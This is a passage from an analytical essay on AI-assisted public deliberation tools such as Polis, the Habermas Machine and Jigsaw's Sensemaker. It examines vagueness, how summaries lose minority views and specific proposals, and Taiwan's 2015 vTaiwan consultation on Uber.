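The statements may also have varied too little in vagueness and support to reveal much. The usual limit of 140 characters leaves little room for detailed proposals. Most statements are also popular already, so vagueness can't add much support. In the data that Gelauff collected, only 17% of votes on participants' own statements were disagreements.

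How Polis chose which statements to show could also hide an effect. In 2022 it used a lottery that favored statements that others had already accepted, so statements that failed early, whether vague or specific, would have collected few votes and might have dropped out of the main analysis. This can't explain the Uber result, because Polis gave every statement equal priority in 2015. Removing the minimum response rate also revealed no advantage for vagueness.

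Finally, the researchers observed existing statements and did not vary their wording. Angry comments can be both vague and unpopular, which could hide any extra support for vague, pleasant ones. All the statements were machine-translated from Chinese or German, which can add or remove ambiguity. A cleaner test would randomly assign half the participants in a conversation to see a vague version of a proposal and the other half to see a precise version.

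### Weaker agreement with the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine data include a seven-point scale of agreement, which Polis votes lack. Dong and colleagues took the sessions with a representative sample of the UK population and scored the 612 statements that had ranked first in their groups on eight policy questions. They then looked at the 203 group discussions that had begun with at least one supporter and one opponent of the proposal.

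As ambiguity increased, the share of people who strongly agreed with their group's statement fell significantly. The shares who agreed slightly or were neutral together rose by a similar amount, while the share who disagreed changed little. Dong and colleagues conclude that ambiguity doesn't win over opponents and makes supporters less enthusiastic.

The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is indirect, because the analysis combines the ratings of supporters and opponents. A vague statement might have won over some opponents and lost as many supporters, leaving the total who disagreed unchanged. The groups may also have differed in ways that affected both the wording and the ratings. For example, a group split three to two probably gets a more hedged statement than one split four to one, and its members might be less enthusiastic about any statement.

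These statements also came through two rounds of selection, in which the machine's reward model chose a few drafts from 16 and the participants then ranked those. If very vague or very specific drafts usually lost, they would be missing from the analysis. The scores are ranks within each question, so the most and least ambiguous statements might differ only slightly in ambiguity.

Some of this would be easy to check, because participants rated both the winners and the losing finalists, and the public data include them all. Comparing the ambiguity of the winner with that of the losers in the same group would remove differences between groups, but the comparison would still leave out the drafts that the reward model rejected.

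If the pattern is real, vagueness does not lower a statement's approval on Polis unless people become neutral and pass, because a person who moves from strong to slight agreement still clicks "agree". Rankings can show differences that approval votes don't, as the peacebuilders' rankings did with the ceasefire. Platforms might therefore discourage vagueness better by asking how strongly people agree, or which of several acceptable statements they prefer, than by changing the bridging formula.

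### Clear but trivial

A statement can also be clear but have little content. "Nobody should get hurt on Mill Lane" is unambiguous, but nearly every plan the council might consider is compatible with it. If all the raters judge that it permits every case, m is 1 each time and the DELTA score is 0, which is also the score of a precise by-law that everyone interprets the same way.

A council could claim to have followed the welcoming line whatever it did with the street. The line could therefore look highly ambiguous if raters dispute such claims, or completely clear if they accept them all. The prompt in the Polis and Habermas Machine runs asked whether a proposal supported or was compatible with a statement's principles, and a truism can pass that test fairly easily.

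Dong and colleagues come close to making this point in the instructions for one of their direct ratings. They score the net-zero rule for buildings 6 out of 7 for ambiguity, but score a call for more investment in renewable energy with affordable bills for poor households only 3. The second statement scores lower because it names no mechanism or amount, which makes it harder to find a case that people would dispute. Leaving out detail can therefore make a text less ambiguous by this definition.

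Given this distinction, the null result doesn't rule out an advantage for truisms. Workable compromises and truisms could both do well on Polis and both have low ambiguity scores, so the data would show no advantage for ambiguity even if truisms regularly won. If there were many popular truisms, they could even produce a negative correlation like the one in the energy conversation. Dong and colleagues suggest that people on both sides may want a concrete solution they can trust. That is plausible, but their scores can't distinguish this explanation from the popularity of truisms.

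The judgments they collected might. For a truism, the average judgment m is close to 1 in every case. For a useful proposal, it is close to 1 in some cases and close to 0 in others, because people agree about what the proposal allows and what it rules out. Four times the variance of m across the cases gives a second number between 0 and 1, which would measure how well a statement separates one course of action from another:

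| Kind of statement | Average judgment in ten cases | DELTA | 4 × variance across cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truism | 1 in all ten | 0 | 0 |
| Definite proposal | 1 in five, 0 in five | 0 | 1 |
| Ambiguous statement | 0.5 in all ten | 1 | 0 |

Like DELTA, the second number would depend on the cases, and a narrow set could make a substantive proposal look trivial. But it would allow a direct test of whether truisms win more approval than definite proposals, which the existing analysis doesn't provide. The Agora experiment doesn't settle this either, because the policies from its two groups of students were similarly specific and had similar predicted support.

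Some developers already build in safeguards against empty text. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) describes software that writes a slate, a set of statements that together should represent the range of views. Its prompt tells the language model to take "a single, clear stance", avoid listing several viewpoints and include a very high level of detail. To keep meaningless statements out of the slate, the software also requires each statement to have at least ten words for a dataset about drugs and eight for one from Bowling Green. The length rule is a weak safeguard, since the welcoming line about Mill Lane has twelve words and would pass.

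## What AI summaries and selected quotations leave out

Councils and ministries seldom read hundreds of statements and their scores. They usually read a report that condenses the consultation, and a proposal left out of that report has little chance of influencing the decision, however specific or popular it was. Software increasingly does the condensing because there is so much to read. The UK's Department for Transport, which runs about 55 consultations a year, has built a tool with the Alan Turing Institute to sort the responses into themes.

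An individual comment can affect the wording of a rule. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million public comments on US federal rules and used language models to match them with the text of the rules. When a comment matched a provision that the agency then changed, the new text used the commenter's own wording in 11% of cases, compared with 26% for newly added provisions. A summary that gave only the broad theme of such a comment would leave out the wording the agency used.

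### From comments to a report

Suppose 2,000 people write to the council about Mill Lane. Tools differ in the details, but most take four steps, and a view can disappear at any of them:

1. A model groups the comments by topic. The baker's comment about the school run and the shop's takings could go under "traffic" or "local business", and a comment that fits no topic may end up under "Other".
2. The model breaks the comments into short claims. A resident who would accept the closure *if* deliveries can get through may turn into one claim in favour of the closure and another about deliveries, with nothing to connect them.
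3. It summarizes the claims under each topic, and often summarizes those summaries again. The carer's 8.30 visit becomes "some residents raised concerns about access".
4. The software or the organiser picks a few quotations to illustrate each theme. These may be the only words from participants that a busy councillor reads.

The *tttc-turbo documentation* describes how one version of Talk to the City turns responses into "atomic" claims under topics and subtopics. The AI Objectives Institute, which developed Talk to the City, specifies that a report should also show quotations from individual responses beside the claims they support. A reader who doubts a claim can then check it against the quotations, and might find a condition that the claim left out.

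Even the names of the topics affect what a reader learns. DSIT's *Consult* describes a tool from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that first records whether each response agrees or disagrees with a proposal. It then generates topics, merges similar ones and rewords any that imply a stance. "The closure would ruin the shops" and "the closure would help the shops" could both end up under "effect on shops". Neutral labels avoid favouring one side, and each response's stance is still recorded separately. But a councillor who sees only a ranked list of topics will learn that people mentioned an effect on shops, not which effect they expected.

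### Inside Sensemaker

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has released two quite different versions of its open-source Sensemaker tools. Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation* covers the first, which is for platforms such as Polis. For each subtopic, the software describes the main themes, the common ground and the differences of opinion. Several of its rules affect which views get through:

- It finds themes from the text alone, without using the votes, and describes at most five per subtopic.
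- It picks the statements for common ground and differences from the votes alone, and leaves out any statement with fewer than 20 votes.
- A short section near the top covers only the five subtopics with the most statements.
- The overview doesn't draw on the common ground or the differences.

The 20-vote minimum is sensible, since two votes in favour are weak evidence of wider support. But on Polis, late statements and statements that people skip tend to collect few votes, so a detailed proposal could fall short of the minimum for reasons unrelated to its merits. The last rule seems harder to defend, because anyone who reads only the overview will learn what people talked about but not where they agreed or disagreed.

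The software also rates agreement in each subtopic from "low" to "high" relative to the other subtopics, so the least divided subtopic could get a "high" even in a bitterly divided conversation.

Jigsaw built in some safeguards. The sections on agreement and disagreement cite the underlying statements, so readers can look up the wording and the votes. When Jigsaw reran the software, it sorted comments into the same topics about 90% of the time. In April 2025, processing about 1,000 statements cost less than a dollar.

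The newer version works from free-text survey answers and doesn't need votes. According to documentation from Cosla, which maintains its own copy of the code, a model identifies the topics and the opinions within them, and extracts a quotation from each response. It summarizes the quotations for each opinion, then the opinion summaries for each topic, then the topic summaries for the overview. The carer's visit appears in the overview only if it is included in all three rounds of summaries.

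A response that doesn't fit any topic may be dropped before the summarizing starts. The software saves one file with these "Other" responses and one without, and according to its documentation, final reports often exclude them. The sample commands for the next steps use the file without them, so an organiser who copies those commands will drop every such response. The responses are still on the organiser's computer, but a reader of the report would have no reason to ask for them.

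The newer tools can also draft propositions and rank them with a "simulated jury", in which a model predicts how participants would vote. The ranking is meant to identify statements likely to win broad agreement, which organisers can then test in a poll. An optional last step rewrites propositions in simpler language. The ranking brings predicted approval back into a process that began with people's own reasons, so the poll is an important check on the model's predictions.

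Participants can also distort a generated consensus through the text they submit, a problem Gudiño-Rosero (2026) examines in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*.

### From Claude in 2023 to newer models

An early trial showed how much a summary depends on what the model can read at once. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) reports the Bowling Green experiment that produced the bland consensus lines Connor criticized. At first, Claude could read only small batches of the comments and votes, so the researchers merged its summaries of each batch. The merged summary listed topics of "general agreement", such as traffic and urban planning, without saying what people had agreed on. It also said that one group mostly disagreed with comments about the opioid crisis, but not which side that group was on.

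The researchers then tried a version of Claude that could read the whole conversation at once. This time, the summary showed that one group leaned towards treating addiction as a health issue and the other towards harsher sentences for drug users. Small and colleagues called this a marked improvement, and the example supports their assessment.

The new summary was specific about disagreements, such as sanctuary cities and marijuana, but its account of the consensus was still mostly about "investing in the community good" and better infrastructure. That account omitted two demands that residents had overwhelmingly approved, for fibre internet and for officials to abstain from certain votes. It also included investment in education as common ground, although according to the passage on disagreements, one group opposed more money for schools. An organiser looking for a line about what the town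 wants would probably quote the consensus passage, which was the weaker of the two.

Models also tend to be general when they write about policy from scratch. Spangher and colleagues asked models how proposed federal rules should change, and only 18–30% of the feedback matched points that real commenters had made. The feedback was broad, with few citations or specifics and little lived experience. They tested writing rather than summarizing, but if people started using chatbots to draft their comments, that detail would be missing before the comments were summarized.

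Newer models are very good at identifying which side a comment is on, but much less consistent in identifying its main argument. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, classify 1,260 public comments on a US rule about the food that shops must stock if they accept food stamps. Each model had to identify a comment's stance and sum up its main argument as a theme of one or two words. In a sample that the researchers had labelled themselves, the models got the stance right 91–96% of the time. But all four named the same theme for only 1.4% of comments, and they named three or four different themes for 78%.

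In one comment, a convenience store worker warned that rules on how many items to display would leave fresh food to spoil. GPT-5.4 labelled the comment "small store burden", two other models used "small business impact", and Gemini used "inventory waste". All three labels are fair, but only Gemini's includes the worker's reason. Officials reading a report organised around the other labels would learn only the predictable fact that small shops were unhappy.

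Labels this short exaggerate the differences. The researchers then gave the models a list of 17 themes written by experts. Full agreement rose to 30% of comments, but for another 61% the models agreed on the stance and disagreed on the theme. Their choices matched the researchers' own for 41–70% of comments, depending on the model. An agency that tested only for stance would rate all four models excellent and would not learn that its choice of model would change what the report was about.

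### How well summaries cover minority views

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, measured coverage with a dataset called DeliberationBank. They collected answers to ten questions from 3,000 people in the US, 300 for each question. Some questions were yes-or-no, such as whether government should provide basic health insurance, and others were open, such as how AI had changed people's lives. Five models then wrote 750 summaries from batches of these opinions.

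Another 4,500 people, six for each summary, wrote down their own opinion and rated the summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

- Representativeness: how far it reflected their own perspective.
- Informativeness: how much useful information it gave.
- Neutrality: whether it was balanced.
- Policy approval: whether they would approve of policymakers using it to make decisions.

The researchers used most of these ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. They then had 18 models summarize up to 300 opinions on each question, and scored every summary against every opinion the model had been given.

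On a scale from 0 to 1, overall scores ranged from 0.55 for the smallest model to 0.62 for GPT-5 mini, a narrow range for models of such different ability. Scores improved as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, then levelled off. These results give little reason to expect that a stronger model alone will solve the problem, although all 18 models date from 2025 or earlier and today's are far stronger.

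To study minority views, Zhu and colleagues collected another 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, about tariffs and about AI in people's lives. One of their two definitions of a minority was people who thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. Summaries represented these people less well than they did everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

The second was people whose answers were unusual in content. The researchers grouped the answers by stance or topic. Within each group, they looked for answers with few others close to them in meaning, using a measure called the local outlier factor:

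local outlier factor = average density around the answer's 20 nearest neighbours / density around the answer itself

A value above 1 means that an answer is more isolated than its neighbours, and the researchers counted the top tenth as the minority. The minority's scores were 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. When the researchers repeated this test with the original ten questions, the average gap was 0.036 and varied only from 0.031 to 0.040 between models. When they picked people at random instead, the gap was about 0.001.

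The scoring scale maps about eight rating points onto the range from 0 to 1, so a gap of 0.036 equals roughly 0.3 of a point on the five-point scale that people used, and a gap of 0.08 equals about 0.6. These shortfalls are modest, but they occurred with every model.

The two minorities overlapped by less than 10%. One person who felt in the minority was unsure about tariffs, as many others were. Another person thought tariffs would help restart conversations about race and didn't consider this a minority view, though hardly anyone else had suggested it. On Mill Lane, the first kind might be a trader who quietly supports the closure and assumes no other trader does. The carer with the 8.30 visit would be the second kind. A tool that searches for unusual text might find the carer but miss the trader.

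Some shortfall is reasonable, because a summary of 1,000 opinions would also mislead readers if it gave one person's idea as much space as a common one. The study included no human-written summaries, so it can't show whether people would have covered these minorities better.

The order of the comments seems to matter less than people have feared. In the paper's detailed test, two models summarized 500 and then 1,000 comments, and the researchers compared how well the summaries represented comments from different places in the list. They found no consistent advantage for early or late comments, although the paper's introduction lists sensitivity to order among its findings.

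### Automatic scores for summaries

The minority gaps are calculated from DeliberationJudge's predictions, and its scores correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.48. DeliberationJudge may be worse at recognising an unusual opinion in a summary than a common one, which would make the gaps look larger than they are.

Ordinary language models did worse as judges. Given the same instructions as the human raters, none correlated above 0.4 with the human ratings on any of the four qualities, and the best averaged about 0.20 overall. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation in people's ratings. Some of this may be noise in individual ratings, which no judge could predict. Even so, a model's grade for a report is a weak proxy for what participants would think of it. Generating fifty summaries and keeping the one with the highest grade would make matters worse, because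 the Goodhart problem with approval applies here too.

Measures based on similarity of meaning have different weaknesses. Mahajan's *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (2026) applied one to the Canadian government's summaries of public comments on AI strategy. The government had sorted the responses with language models, and staff had reviewed the results at several stages. For two topics, with about 2,500 and 2,750 responses, Mahajan compared each response with the six sentences of the official summary and recorded its similarity to the closest one.

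Six responses drawn at random would have covered the public's views better than the official summary did. On education, the average similarity was 0.57 for random draws and 0.51 for the official summary, and the results on trust in AI were similar. The comparison is embarrassing but slightly unfair, because random responses are written the way members of the public write and so may resemble other responses in style as well as content. Mahajan accepts that six random comments would not make a usable report.

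The study's headline finding is that the summaries effectively excluded 16.9% and 15.3% of participants. These figures mean very little, because Mahajan counts people as excluded if their similarity is more than one standard deviation below the average. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of people fall below that line, however good the summary is.

The people who fell below the line included 88% of a group that distrusted technology companies and their oversight, and 79% of a group that criticized the way schools adopt technology. Nobody in the groups on workforce skills or on building public trust in AI fell below it. Mahajan concludes that exclusion concentrates among dissenters, which is broadly right but doesn't hold for every sceptical group. Fewer than 1% of a group that was sceptical about AI in education fell below the line, compared with half of a group that wanted transparency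 and regulation.

Similarity scores can also overstate how well a summary covers people's views. Small and colleagues (2023) found that a statement and its opposite scored as almost identical. A summary in favor of AI in schools might therefore appear to cover people who had argued against it.

### Representative or striking quotations

A quotation can restore a reason that the summary left out, but it can also make an unusual view look typical. There is little direct evidence on which effect is more common when these tools choose the quotations.

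Fabricated quotations seem to be a smaller worry than genuine ones that give a false impression of what most people said. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) checked quotations that a model had extracted from interview data and found that all of them were in the data. The only oddity was an ellipsis in one quotation, which might have come from the original text. The human analysts of the same interviews had shortened that quotation and added a comma in their published paper.

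The newer Sensemaker ranks quotations openly. According to Cosla, classifiers score each one for qualities such as reasoning, personal stories and curiosity, and the interactive report shows the highest scorers first by default. This should help keep statements together with their reasons, because the baker's comment would rank above the line about a safe and welcoming street. But the scores don't measure how many people share a view. If forty traders each write "No closure, full stop" and one writes a thoughtful paragraph in favour, the paragraph will probably come first. The report would make the discussion look more reflective than it was, and possibly more favourable to the closure.

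Extraction can also remove context. The documentation suggests that organisers who want to keep the full context turn it off and show whole responses.

A tool that selects quotations has no obvious right answer to learn from. *Context-Based Quotation Recommendation* (2020) asked two journalists to identify the passages that news articles had quoted from White House speeches and briefings, and they found it hard. The researchers also trained a model for the task. When it selected a different paragraph from the one in the article, people still judged its selection relevant and quotable 85% of the time. An organiser could therefore pick convenient quotations without any of them looking odd.

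Organisers are probably most tempted by lines that are general, portable and distinctively worded, like the memorable film lines that Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues studied. A resident of Mill Lane might write such a line, "a street is only as safe as its smallest walker", and a local newspaper would gladly quote it. The baker's sentence about a third of the takings is tied to one shop and one street, which makes it less portable but much more useful to the council.

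*RA-MTR* (2025) trains a model to find inspirational quotations in long documents. Bohn and Ling, who studied magazine pull quotes, suggested investigating how to make a phrase more suitable as a pull quote without changing its meaning. In a civic tool, that would mean rewording what participants had said, and readers might mistake the better wording for conviction. None of this work used public consultations, so the link between memorable phrasing and civic reports is still a guess. It would be fairly easy to test by comparing the quotations a tool selects with a random sample from the same theme.

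### Human note-takers

People who write reports also omit and select, as Small and colleagues point out. They add that analysing one Polis conversation by hand takes dozens of hours. A human report on a citizens' assembly usually gives the final recommendations and little about how the members reached them. AI can recover some of this missing detail. *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies* (2025) used language models on an assembly's transcripts to reconstruct how each member's views had developed.

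The best comparisons between AI tools and human reviewers are of how they sort responses into themes. For Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a UK consultation on disability benefits and employment support. The tool's choices of theme matched the reviewers' more closely than the reviewers' choices matched one another. This is a strong result, but it also shows how much careful reviewers can differ.

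The same tool did well on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (2026) gives it an F1 score of 0.76. F1 combines the share of the tool's choices that matched the reviewers' with the share of the reviewers' choices that the tool found. If both shares were 0.76, the tool would miss about one in four of the reviewers' choices. Its ranking of themes was still nearly identical to the expert reviewers', because scattered mistakes hardly affect a theme with hundreds of mentions, though they could greatly affect a theme with only three.

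Human labels are not a fixed standard either. When Najera and colleagues showed a human annotator the models' labels for 40 comments, the annotator revised 21 labels. The annotator evidently learned from the models, but nine of the revisions introduced ideas that no model had suggested in its first attempt.

None of these tests compares finished reports. The closest is the Habermas Machine's comparison with amateur mediators, which covered only small groups and found no clear difference in how well the two represented the minority view. A proper test would give the same few thousand comments to experienced report writers and to a current model, then ask the commenters whether they could find their views in each report.

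Participants rarely get that chance. People Powered's *Using AI after a participatory process finishes* notes that many of these tools show their results only to the organisers. But showing people a summary is not enough. DemocracyNext reports that when organisers hand a group a machine-written summary as "what you said", practitioners describe it as a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own work. DemocracyNext prefers a first draft that a facilitator has reviewed and the group can still change. The carer could then point out that the 8.30 visit was missing.

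## Opinion clustering in public consultations

Public consultations involve an authority that has to act on the result, unlike the experiments and text measurements discussed so far. The best-known example is Taiwan's 2015 consultation on Uber, and enough records survive to follow some of its statements from the first vote to the eventual rule.

### Taiwan asks about Uber

vTaiwan was a consultation process that the Taiwanese government built with volunteers from g0v, a community of civic programmers. Polis handled one stage of it. For a month from mid-July 2015, people could vote on whether UberX, whose drivers carried passengers in their private cars, had to follow the same laws as taxis and rental firms. According to Small and colleagues, the organisers invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers, and paid for Facebook posts to reach a wider mix of people.

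In *Sorting a Public*, an outside re-analysis of the data, Moats and Tseng count 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes, or about 27 votes per participant. For their analysis, the developers removed people who had voted too little and statements that moderators had rejected, which left 1,238 participants and 98 statements.

The consultation page, *UberX 自用車載客*, told people to start each entry with "I feel" (the Chinese can also mean "I think"), to put separate feelings in separate entries and not to ask questions. These rules make the votes easier to analyse, but they also invite feelings more than proposals, and may account for some of the generality in the results.

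Uber published its own analysis of the votes, *uberX 載客意見徵集分析報告*. It gives overall approval figures for twelve statements, which fall into three rough kinds:

| Statement | Voters | Agreed | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the supervision and rating of taxis, so that their service matches Uber's | 233 | 95% | General aim |
| Vet drivers, protect everyone's interests and put safety first | 471 | 94% | General aim |
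| UberX cars should carry passenger liability insurance | 555 | 92% | Specific proposal |
| Laws should change with technology | 396 | 91% | General aim |
| The sharing economy reduces waste | 413 | 87% | Claim |
| Uber can create flexible jobs | 417 | 87% | Claim |
| Set fair transport rules instead of protecting vested interests | 429 | 86% | General aim |
| Booking by app makes detours less likely | 415 | 84% | Claim |
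| Paid ride-sharing is workable | 487 | 82% | Claim |
| Uber offers rides in high-end cars | 407 | 81% | Claim |
| Uber is a sharing platform and not an employer | 396 | 78% | Claim |
| Uber resolves complaints faster than taxi firms | 311 | 75% | Claim |

Of the twelve statements Uber listed, one is a specific proposal, four are general aims and seven are claims about Uber or the sharing economy. Someone else might sort one or two differently, and Uber had an obvious interest in which statements it listed. Still, the specific proposal came third on approval and had the most voters.

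Uber opened its analysis with three points of consensus: people support the sharing economy, the law should keep up with technology, and safety matters most. The insurance requirement, which would have cost Uber money, appeared two pages later. The organisers did something similar at a follow-up meeting on 27 August, where the facilitator began the results by telling the room that technology and law should advance with the times and that safety was the most important thing (transcript on archive.tw, 2015).

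In this case, voters supported a concrete demand about as much as the general statements, but the people presenting the results put the general statements first. This is some evidence that quotable text can be selected after the scoring.

Participants also disagreed sharply, and Polis sorted them into two opinion groups, which the developers describe as broadly for and against Uber. Opponents worried about safety, lax regulation and unfair competition, while supporters thought that Uber's drivers were safer and its existing regulation sufficient. In Uber's analysis, 81% of people who had used the service agreed that passengers already had enough protection for Uber to operate, compared with 34% of those who had not. Uber concluded that riding with it builds trust, but it may equally be that people who already trusted Uber were more likely to ride with it.

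### One sentence, several readings

The August meeting brought together the transport ministry, tax officials, Uber, a large taxi company, a taxi association and several academics, and almost a hundred people watched online. The meeting was a chance to find out what the agreed statements committed anyone to.

The statement about fair rules and vested interests had 86% approval. The facilitator explained that "vested interests" didn't necessarily mean taxi firms, since Uber had plenty of resources and could count as one too. The ministry's representative said taxi drivers were not a vested interest, because anyone could still join the trade, and argued that Taiwan's taxi regulations were not out of date, because other countries were adopting very similar rules. Uber's managers, who spoke next, cited the support for updating the law as a reason to write new rules for services like theirs. People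 could evidently approve these statements and still disagree about everything the government had to decide.

This one example doesn't show that vague statements win more votes, and Dong and colleagues found no such pattern when they analyzed ambiguity in the same consultation. The meeting does show that a vague statement can win and still settle little.

People could check the more definite claims. When Uber told the meeting that it provided NT$20 million of extra insurance for passengers and third parties, one participant asked which insurer and which policy. The participant also asked how much of a NT$1,000 fare stayed in Taiwan, and pointed out that whether Uber's drivers were employees was a legal question, whatever 80% of voters thought.

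The facilitator also acknowledged that some of the six joint recommendations from Polis contradicted one another. The scoring can't prevent this, because it rates each statement separately. Ten statements can each have 90% approval even if nobody approves of all ten. Somebody therefore still has to turn the list of popular statements into an agreed programme.

### The rule and the fines

Tang, who presented the Polis results in 2015 and later became Taiwan's digital minister, has said the consensus was that Uber had to pay taxes, display its registration prominently and provide proof of insurance. These specific requirements resemble those on a slide that a legal research institute showed at the August meeting. The slide drew on US practice and listed oversight, tax, and registration with insurance. The requirements may have come as much from the institute's comparison with other countries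 as from the votes.

The transport ministry later created a new category called the diversified taxi. The text of the amended regulations, *汽車運輸業管理規則部分條文修正條文對照表*, sets these conditions:

- Passengers must book through an online platform. The cars can't cruise for customers or wait at ordinary taxi ranks.
- Before booking, passengers must be able to see the car's make, plate number and year, the driver's registration and ratings, and an estimated fare.
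- The operator must track the car's location and route, let passengers rate the service, and move to fully electronic payment on a stated schedule.
- The operator must state its passenger liability insurance, which can't fall below a legal minimum.
- The cars may not be taxi yellow, and firms can set their own fares within an approved range.

Several of these conditions match statements that participants had voted on in the consultation, about tracking every trip by GPS, letting customers rate taxis, and insurance. Moats and Tseng credit the vTaiwan consensus with getting the ministry to revise several clauses. This is the best evidence in the case that opinion clustering can influence a detailed rule.

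However, the official notes beside the clauses give other reasons, such as the needs of older and disabled passengers, tourism and rural transport. They don't mention vTaiwan. Neither does the *調查報告*, a 2018 report on the Uber affair by the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog. According to the report, the ministry had already given Uber three conditions in January 2015, six months before the vote. Uber would get no exception from the rules on private and commercial cars, would have the transport ministry as its regulator, and would have to pay tax on its Taiwanese income. The consultation may have strengthened the government's position, but parts of the consensus were government policy before the vote.

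The new category did not end the dispute either. In November 2015 an Uber executive promised the cabinet that the company would arrange insurance, pay tax and work within the law, but the Control Yuan found that no concrete steps followed. In July 2016, 2,000 taxis joined a protest in Taipei. The ministry completed the diversified-taxi rules that October, but Uber kept using private cars. The government then moved to raise the maximum fine from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million, which Uber called "a rushed decision, taken without consultation" (Fortune, 2016).

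Between 6 January and 10 February 2017, regulators fined Uber 43 times, for a total of NT$1.03 billion. Uber stopped using private cars on 10 February, which the Control Yuan attributes to the fines, and returned in April with rental firms. By April 2018 only 1,112 diversified taxis were on the road, 1.3% of all taxis, and the Control Yuan thought that most taxi firms were still waiting to see how the scheme worked out.

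Another dispute followed over the rental cars. When the ministry passed a stricter rule in 2019, Uber (2019) complained that the ministry had ignored 7,000 public comments. Tang has since described Uber as a fully registered taxi fleet that never undercuts the meter. According to Tang, the law it operates under also lets rural carers form co-operatives and charge for rides. This is close to what many participants wanted in 2015, but it took several years, heavy fines and at least two more rounds of rule-making, so it would be an overstatement to say that the consultation resolved the conflict.

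### The moderator's part

In Moats and Tseng's published list of Polis statements, 73 of the first 134 entries survived moderation, and 44 of those 73 came from the moderator's own account. This gives mixed support to the developers' claim that Polis shifts the power to set the agenda from organisers to participants.

Some were opening statements, which every conversation needs. The moderator entered one of these, a proposal to require passenger insurance for Uber cars, about two weeks before official voting began. A participant suggested almost the same thing on the second day of voting, and moderators removed that version. So participants did want the insurance requirement, the only specific proposal in Uber's list, but they were probably voting on an organiser's wording.

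Others were shorter versions of what participants had written. One participant argued that Taipei's taxi drivers already faced fierce competition from the metro, buses and shared bicycles, and that admitting Uber would make their lives harder. The moderator replaced this with a statement that Uber would make it difficult for taxi drivers to survive. The new statement is easier to vote on, but it leaves out the participant's reason. The moderator, not an algorithm, cut it because the format needed short statements with one idea each.

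Moats and Tseng also question the split into two camps. The software found four opinion groups on the first official day of voting, three on the second and two on the third. Comments that simply praised or attacked Uber became common shortly after the split into two. Showing people two opposing groups may have encouraged them to write like members of one, although the votes may have reflected a division that was already forming. Many people in the "anti-Uber" group liked the cheap fares and flexible work, and many in the "pro-Uber" group wanted insurance and local regulation. The network maps behind this finding use only positive votes, so they may understate how divided people were.

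### Bowling Green in 2018 and 2025

The 2018 conversation in Bowling Green asked residents what should change in the area and collected 896 statements, all of them public. Connor lists the ten with the highest ratio of agreement to disagreement.

Four of the ten are specific proposals: a fibre option for internet, home internet service from the city's utility company, a requirement to consider traffic for every proposed development, and a rule that officials abstain from votes on projects they have connections to. Two more concern a particular place but leave the action fairly open, such as improving traffic flow on Scottsville Road. The other four are general demands, such as cheaper cable or more say for citizens, but even these are more specific than the line about a safe and welcoming Mill Lane.

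The list has a different weakness, in that five of its ten items are about cable or internet service. Excluding passes, approval ranges only from 95.5% to 98%, so a handful of votes could reorder the whole list. A council that read it as a ranking of priorities would conclude that broadband mattered more than anything else. That may be true, but several people entering the same popular complaint could produce the same result.

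None of the six consensus statements Claude later wrote from this conversation is a specific proposal. As Connor points out, Claude also changed who is supposed to act. Residents mostly put the burden on local government, and accused developers of "calling the shots" and cable companies of price gouging. Claude mostly wrote about what "we" should do, or what could be improved, without saying who should improve it. Someone who read only these statements would not learn that residents were angry with anybody.

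In early 2025 Warren County, which includes Bowling Green, ran a much larger conversation about the area's future, using Polis to collect votes and Jigsaw's tools to summarize the results. Nearly 8,000 residents submitted about 4,000 statements and cast more than a million votes. The average participant voted on roughly 130 statements, or about 3% of the total. Residents widely agreed that they wanted more medical specialists locally, so that patients would not have to travel to Nashville, and they split over legalizing recreational marijuana. The county passed the results to volunteer groups working on its long-term plan.

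More than 2,000 of the statements drew at least 80% agreement. Which of these a busy official sees depends more on what the summary includes, and on which examples someone picks from it, than on how much approval each statement received.

### Public rules for a chatbot

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis in 2023 to ask about 1,000 US adults what rules an AI chatbot should follow. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis found two opinion groups, which agreed on most statements but disagreed about some larger questions of value, such as whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty.

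The researchers merged similar statements that had support in both groups, reworded them as instructions and used them as a "constitution", a set of written principles for training a model. About half of the ideas in this constitution overlapped with Anthropic's existing one. The new model showed less social bias on a standard test than a model trained on Anthropic's version, and did about as well at language and mathematics.

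General statements had practical effects here because training applied them to thousands of particular answers. A council can't apply "be fair to everyone" this way, since people would argue about each case. No one is consulted when the model applies the principle to a case, so the participants have approved the principle but not the model's interpretation of it. Because the constitution left out the contested statements, it also gave the model no guidance from the public on the questions that had divided people.

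The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. For Claude 3, released in 2024, the company kept its own constitution and added one principle from the public exercise. That principle, on respect for disability rights, is at least fairly definite.

### Illusions of consensus

Connor mainly argues that Polis's developers have changed what consensus means. In the older view, people produce it by talking to one another. The developers treat it as a pattern already present in people's opinions that software can reveal. Connor thinks the result is often an "illusion of consensus": people appear to agree, but the agreement has too little substance to act on and hides conflicts over power and money.

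The article starts with a complaint from Rogier de la Rive Box, the Dutch civic leader who saw no connection between the "consensus" statements on Polis. He believes that consensus requires discussion in person, and his association is now building its own alternative. The association also dropped Polis over concerns about data protection, because Polis is American.

His complaint is fair, and the contradictory recommendations in Taiwan illustrate it. But Polis works as intended when it lists unconnected statements, since its developers describe it as assuming no relationship between comments. The problem is the word "consensus", which suggests that people agreed on something together.

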